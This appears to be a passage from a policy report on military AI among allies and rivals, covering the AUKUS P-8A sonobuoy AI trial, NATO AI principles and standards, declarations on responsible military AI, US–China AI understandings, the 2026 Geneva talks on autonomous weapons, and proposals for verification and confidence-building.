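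| July 2026 | Hawaii | Practised protecting seabed infrastructure with underwater vehicles |
| October 2026 | Southern California | Tested autonomous and crewed systems at sea |

The P-8A trial is the clearest success. The AI analysed data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says this lets the allies find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. The aircrew stayed in control, and an officer called the AI "a helper, not a decider" (*AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre*, 2025).

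Britain also flies P-8s and helped to develop the AI. But in June 2026, 11 months after the Australian trial, a British minister said only that the Royal Air Force planned to use it "in the future", according to Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026). Meanwhile, Britain was learning from its partners' data. Even for a close ally, the delay in adoption was already longer than the lag between American and Chinese models.

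Bryce Barros's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (ASPI, 2026) warns of the same problem across the programme. It points out that a successful experiment does not by itself put anything in the hands of troops. It recommends that the partners start from a shared military problem and measure how long they take to get a solution into service. The partners chose their first "signature project", equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, only in May 2026. The Australian Department of Defence expects deliveries to start in 2027.

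Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that Britain and the United States are setting up a separate AI partnership between their defence ministries, which is too new to have results. All these partners were already capable and trusted one another, so their progress is weak evidence of how quickly an alliance could help a member with few engineers.

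### Help with cyber defence

An ally can help a lagging member find flaws in its networks without giving it a restricted AI model. In the months before Russia's 2022 invasion, American military specialists worked alongside Ukrainians to look for intruders in Ukrainian networks. With modern AI, such a team could examine far more software.

Allied engineers could also help a slow country install patches. If they cut installation time from 60 days to 10, the country would be exposed to each published flaw for 50 fewer days, even without access to frontier AI. This would help the country more than a model that added another thousand flaws to its list of those to patch.

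A state that searches an ally's systems for flaws learns a great deal about that ally's weaknesses, so some governments may refuse the help. They also can't be sure that the helper will report everything it finds. The NSA, for example, kept secret for years the Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack later used against British hospitals.

### Extended deterrence

A promise to defend an ally can prevent an attack even if the ally's own forces are far behind. Suppose a state with a temporary AI edge wants to seize a border district from its neighbour. The attacker gains 10 if nobody intervenes and loses 30 if the neighbour's protector does. It would attack only if it thought the chance of intervention was below 25 per cent. If its AI edge cut its loss from a war with the protector to 10, it would attack at any chance below 50 per cent. The protector would then have to make its promise more believable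 just to keep the neighbour as safe as before.

Speed could weaken the promise further, because an attacker might hope to finish before the allies agree on a response. NATO had a similar worry in the 1970s. Until 1978 its analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which would give NATO's leaders a week to decide what to do. Soviet improvements cut the preparation time to 14 days and the decision time to four. Lin-Greenberg recounts that NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for politicians.

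Letting commanders act alone could help against AI-enabled attacks, but a commander with this authority may start a fight that no government wanted and is a better target for forged orders. Stationing allied troops on the border carries less of this risk. An attacker would have to fight them at once, so it could not count on the protector staying out.

American protection helped persuade West Germany and South Korea not to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. A similar bargain might discourage allies from starting secret AI projects that a rival that leads in AI would want to destroy. This bargain would be harder to reach because frontier AI is also commercially valuable, and few allies would give up the industry in return for a promise of protection.

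### Dependence, theft and alarm

A supplier has leverage over an ally that depends on its AI, but only up to the difference in value between its model and the ally's best alternative. Suppose access to the best American model is worth 10 to a government and an open-weight model is worth 8. The supplier can demand concessions worth up to 2 before the government would be better off switching. If the open model is worth only 3 for defending networks, where the lag is longer, the supplier can demand up to 7. Allies therefore gain bargaining power from open models even if they never use them.

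Sharing a model also creates more places from which it could be stolen. A user who queries a model in an American data centre never receives its weights, although they can still try to copy the model through distillation. An ally that runs the model on its own classified network must hold the weights there. This arrangement best protects the ally from losing access, but it also most exposes the model to theft. The supplier could reduce its risk by sharing the weights of last year's model and offering access to this year's by subscription.

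States outside the alliance may find such sharing threatening. From China's point of view, AUKUS software that finds submarines faster could one day help find those that carry Chinese nuclear missiles. An alliance that pools its computing power could also make its rivals expect a sudden loss of relative strength, which makes preventive attacks attractive. Small, steady steps would be less provocative than one large transfer, but they would leave the lagging member exposed for longer.

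Outsiders might be somewhat reassured if many governments had to agree before an alliance used its AI in an attack. NATO's version of Maven does little to reassure them. American commands around the world were already using Maven before NATO bought it, so the United States can use its own version without its allies' agreement.

### Middle powers that go their own way

Some middle powers want their own models because they fear losing access to American ones. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That August, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build national models. Two months later the American company Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. South Korea could therefore stop relying on American models and still depend on American hardware.

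Whether such efforts narrow the gap depends largely on whether countries combine them. If a coalition controlled half of the AI computing power outside the United States and China, it would have about 9 per cent of the world's total, nearly as much as China. If ten national projects split that share equally, each would have less than 1 per cent. Even a united coalition would struggle to use its full share, because businesses already need much of it for other work.

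If ten countries each train a similar general-purpose model, they waste most of the money they spend on training. They would waste less if they started from one open model and adapted it to their own languages, maps and military equipment. These adaptations cost far less than training a new model, and each army would need its own adaptations anyway.

Europe has paid for independence from an ally's technology before. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites less accurate. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, even though GPS was free, partly to avoid depending on a signal another government controlled. Galileo has been useful as insurance. But navigation satellites last for many years, while an AI model can fall behind in months, so similar insurance for AI would cost more to maintain.

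A coalition that excludes the leading AI state would also have to settle who hosts the chips and who can cut off whose access. It might avoid the worst disputes by sharing the cost of training and giving every member a full copy of the model's weights. No member could then switch off another's model, but a thief could steal the weights by breaching any one member.

Small states can also gain influence by being unusually good at one thing. Estonia has little conventional military strength, but its expertise gave it a leading role in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine. Lin-Greenberg expects the same to happen with AI. A member that learned to use ordinary models especially well could teach its allies, which would give them another reason to defend it.

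## Can shared standards and agreements between rivals reduce the danger?

Agreements between rivals can probably make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but those reached by late 2026 would not stop one state from pulling ahead in AI or from using its lead. None of them limits how capable a state's AI may become or lets outsiders check what a state has built. Allies can agree on standards more easily than rivals can, because they want their forces to fight together.

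Shared standards let allies' systems work together and give lagging allies a common level to reach. Between rivals, they make each side's conduct easier to understand and sometimes easier to limit. They don't make countries equally strong, so a country with 20,000 drones is still far ahead of one with 20, even if both test their drones the same way.

### NATO's principles, tests and technical agreements

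In 2021 NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI. Its use should be lawful, people should be accountable for its use, and users should be able to understand and trace its results. It should also be reliable, operators should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways, and developers should try to reduce harmful bias. These are political commitments that no court can enforce. The EU's AI Act is binding on the many NATO members that belong to the EU, but it exempts military systems.

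NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to put the principles into practice. The board began work on a certification standard, which would let armed forces and their suppliers check a project against the principles. In 2024 NATO's revised AI strategy also called for a network of test centres across the alliance.

Shared testing could help small members most. If one ally spends six months testing software that recognises tanks, nine others can accept its results and each avoid most of that work. They would still need to run some tests themselves, because software that works in Norwegian snow may fail in a Turkish summer.

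NATO also has more than a thousand standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, on matters from ammunition to the format of drone video. One of them, STANAG 4586, sets out how drones and control stations exchange messages, so that one country's station can work with another's drone. It has five levels, ranging from a station that only receives the drone's data indirectly to one that can launch, fly and land the drone.

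Each NATO government decides whether to ratify a standardization agreement (STANAG) and may attach reservations. NATO cannot punish a member that ratifies one but doesn't implement it. The main pressure to comply is practical, since a force that can't exchange data with its allies is of limited use in joint operations. Compatible equipment would also matter in a crisis. A member whose neighbour had gained a temporary advantage could use borrowed drones sooner if its own stations could already control them, and it would gain more from access to an ally's AI models if its equipment could use their output.

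### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members but neither China nor Russia. Endorsing states agree to review the legality of military AI, test it throughout its life and train the people who use it. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and operators should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

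An early draft of the declaration also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. The declaration is not legally binding and includes no inspections. Allies and smaller states can still use it as a checklist for their own rules.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call for responsible use that both the United States and China supported. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". It called for human control over nuclear weapons and for efforts to keep AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. The United States endorsed it, but China did not.

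At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign. Some delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, so the fall in support may reflect wider politics as much as doubts about the text.

| Agreement | Support | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
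| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Legal review, testing, training and oversight | Not binding |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | General call for responsible use | Not binding |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | More detailed blueprint, including human control of nuclear weapons | Not binding |
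| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | 20 principles for military AI | Not binding |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | United States and China | Contact about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue | Agreed in September, with few details published |
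| Geneva decision, 2026 | The 128 parties to a UN weapons convention, by consensus | Work on an instrument on autonomous weapons | Mandate for talks that may not lead to binding rules |

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had taken this position publicly. The statement covers the decision to launch but leaves each side free to use AI to search for the other's submarines and mobile missiles. It therefore addresses the danger of an automated launch more than the fear of a disarming strike.

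Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with a round planned for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the AI channel and the dialogue from the Chinese side. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other.

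US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the dialogue should also let the United States and China compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After that summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a broader understanding. He said President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions.

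Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The word "involved" could mean very different things. An officer with ten minutes to approve 100 targets has six seconds for each, and may do little more than press a button. A rival also can't see from outside whether a person approved the targets.

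### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Løvold (2026) describes two proposals in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A group of seven countries wanted a draft ready in 2027 after 25 days of negotiation. A Peruvian ambassador suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

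Midway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. The all-night final session ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

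That account blames Russia for the outcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that some of the reluctant countries already have the technology.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, as other governments did when they banned landmines in 1997. It might discourage a small country from using such weapons against its neighbour, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

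### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that limits on AI would be unusually hard to verify. Inspectors need to tell military uses from civilian ones without learning too many of the host's other secrets. Warships and military aircraft usually look different from civilian ones, so a rival can count many of them from a distance. Nuclear plants need closer inspection, but they stand apart from most of the economy, and a visit to one reveals little about the host's army.

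Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and hard to inspect without exposing secrets. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and may run in the same data centre for both. To find out what it does for the army, inspectors might need to see its code, training data and instructions, which could reveal commercial secrets and weaknesses that the inspectors' government could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail because of it.

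AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it could look like an ordinary cargo ship until it fired. Software updates could turn farm drones into scouts within hours. A state could therefore prepare for war during a short lead with less visible activity.

Governments can make military equipment easier to recognise. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets looked similar and stood on similar launch pads. Both countries later put missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground. Vaynman and Volpe point out that neither country did this to help inspectors, but it made missiles much easier to tell apart from space rockets.

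### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies deliberately create such differences. They want an "AI cartel", a small club that sets standards for its members and stricter ones for everyone else. They doubt that one country could impose the rules, because AI has spread too widely, or that the United States and China could do so alone.

The club might require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or stay on networks separate from civilian ones. It might also require military systems to produce explanations of their decisions, which people could audit. Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the standards. If the club worked, it could reduce the danger from third states, since a buyer planning to attack its neighbour would find it harder to hide the system or get it without conditions.

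Companies would need reasons to join. Vaynman and Volpe find three in other industries. Timber companies accept certification partly because certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the diamond trade, governments provide customs checks that companies could not carry out themselves. AI companies might similarly accept rules to win military contracts, avoid exclusion and get government help with security.

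A watermark can show that a system is military, which helps confirm honest declarations. But a state that wanted to cheat would leave the watermark out, so a missing one doesn't show that a system is civilian. Inspectors would still need some way to find unmarked military systems.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain a huge advantage from it, secret military systems do not give a large or lasting edge, and the rules do not expose valuable company secrets. The cartel is therefore most plausible if AI progress is gradual and leads are short. If governments expected a decisive strategic advantage, they would need limits most but would also have the strongest reason to cheat.

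### Brundage's baseline standards

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the leading states could agree on minimum standards for keeping people in charge of AI, protecting the most capable models from theft, and stopping AI from helping users make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China benefits if the other loses control of its AI, or if a terrorist group steals it. The standard on theft would be awkward for a lagging state that hopes to steal the leader's models. Brundage acknowledges that rivals will sometimes want to hack each other, but thinks they might still agree on a minimum level of security for the five or ten most capable projects.

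Brundage is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe about verification because he would begin with chips. A few companies make the most advanced ones, large data centres are visible, and each chip can do only so many calculations a second. Inspectors could ask a country to account for how it used its computing power, and try to shrink the unexplained portion, which Brundage calls "dark compute".

Suppose a country has 1 million advanced chips, and a forbidden training run would take 100,000 of them 90 days. If the country accounts for 95 per cent of its chips, the 50,000 unaccounted for could finish the run in 180 days. If it accounts for 99 per cent, the remaining 10,000 would need 900 days. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed to a sixth, those 10,000 chips could finish in 150 days. An accounting rule that works one year might therefore be too loose the next.

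Counting chips also reveals little about how they are used. Sarah Kreps suggests in the collection that data such as energy use could help states check one another's AI development without intrusive inspections. Brundage agrees that outside signals can help, but doubts that they would be enough to distinguish military from civilian work. He hopes special hardware could confirm facts about a model without revealing the model. Such methods still need research, and past arms control agreements took years to negotiate even when inspectors knew what to look for.

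To encourage compliance, Brundage suggests early access to useful AI for states that follow the rules, and tariffs or a loss of chips for those that don't. Some chips might have remote off-switches, but whoever controlled the switches could disable the owner's AI at the start of a war. Access to American chips may also be a weaker reward than it looks. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it can legally buy while it tries to develop its own.

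In extreme cases, Brundage would let a coalition threaten force. He distinguishes this from a preventive attack because the target would have broken a known rule. A clear rule would reduce the guesswork that makes such attacks dangerous, but bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could still lead to war, whatever the legal grounds.

### Why would the leader agree?

A leading state has a reason to refuse limits, since they may take away its advantage and give the laggard time to catch up. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The reluctance of some well-armed states in Geneva fits the same pattern.

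The objection is strongest if power is all that matters and the leader is sure to stay ahead. Suppose an unlimited race would give the leader an advantage worth 6, at the laggard's expense, but also a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would mean a loss of 100 for each side. A limit would halve the chance of an accident, which is worth 5 to each side, but the leader would lose its advantage of 6.

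| What the leader takes into account | Effect of losing its edge | Gain from fewer accidents | Payment from the laggard | Net effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power alone | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Power and accidents | −6 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, with a concession from the laggard | −6 | 5 | 2 | +1 |
| Power and accidents, with a 30 per cent chance that the laggard will overtake it | −2.4 | 5 | 0 | +2.6 |

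Shared risk gives the leader a reason to accept limits, but only if it believes the risk is real and expects the limits to reduce it. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's may respond to the danger by racing harder. States will find it easier to agree on limits that require little sacrifice from the leader. Bessent presented the understanding on human involvement as this kind of limit, saying that it had nothing to do with competition. Limits on the spread of dangerous models to criminals or small states could also suit both leading powers, although a small state might see them as an attempt to keep it weak.

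In the table's third row, the laggard gains 11 from the limit and gives up 2, so both sides do better than without a deal. For instance, China could offer secure mineral supplies in return for limits on American military AI. But such a deal faces a commitment problem, because either side could take back its part later. In September, according to ABC News, the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, a weak foundation for a limit that has to last for years.

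Uncertainty about who will lead can also make limits attractive. In 1970, for example, the United States began to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads, four years before the Soviet Union did. The arms agreement the two countries signed in 1972 did not restrict such missiles. The Soviets then put several warheads on their own, larger missiles, which raised American fears of a window of vulnerability. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreement, later said he wished he had thought harder about where these missiles would lead. A ban might have served the United States better than its short lead did.

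American leaders are more likely to accept this argument about models, where their lead is a matter of months, than about chips, where they feel surer of their lead and so have less reason to insure against losing it. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, and he wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese AI.

A limit can also preserve a lead. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain could have. All three avoided an expensive race that Japan would probably have lost, and battleships were large enough to count, which made the limit easier to monitor. But Japan came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty. A ratio for AI that reassures the leading state may likewise offend the one behind, and it would be harder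 to monitor because AI is less visible than battleships.

### What confidence-building measures have achieved

A confidence-building measure is a step such as a hotline, notification or visit that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. It need not limit anyone's weapons, so leaders can accept it more easily than an agreement that does. For AI, Brundage suggests joint safety research, visits to laboratories and advance notice of major model releases.

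Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israel attacked an American ship by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft to the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain this to the Soviets, so that they would not mistake the flights for a move against their allies. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, and on yearly meetings to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although better relations in the 1970s probably helped too.

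A notice is useful only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after telling Russia in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. Before the alarm passed, President Boris Yeltsin had activated the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. Notice of a new AI model could fail in the same way if it reached a foreign ministry but not the officers watching for cyberattacks.

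China has sometimes treated contact as a favour it can withdraw. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. The planned military memorandum and AI channel will therefore help only if officials use them when relations are bad.

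These measures are least effective against a government that has decided to attack. Under a European agreement called the Vienna Document, states must answer questions about unusual troop movements. In February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its build-up, but Russia did not answer and invaded that month. Russia's silence was at least a warning, but a state preparing an AI-enabled cyberattack might make no troop movements that others could ask about.

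Openness can also alarm a rival. Telling a rival about a modest new model before its release might calm fears of a secret breakthrough, but news of a very large advance could convince the rival that it had only weeks to act. A government sharing such news would have to decide what to offer with it, such as talks or a delay in military use.

AI may also shorten the time for talking. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that fighting spreads before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Even a good hotline might be too slow unless the two sides had already agreed how their systems should pause and who had the authority to stop them.
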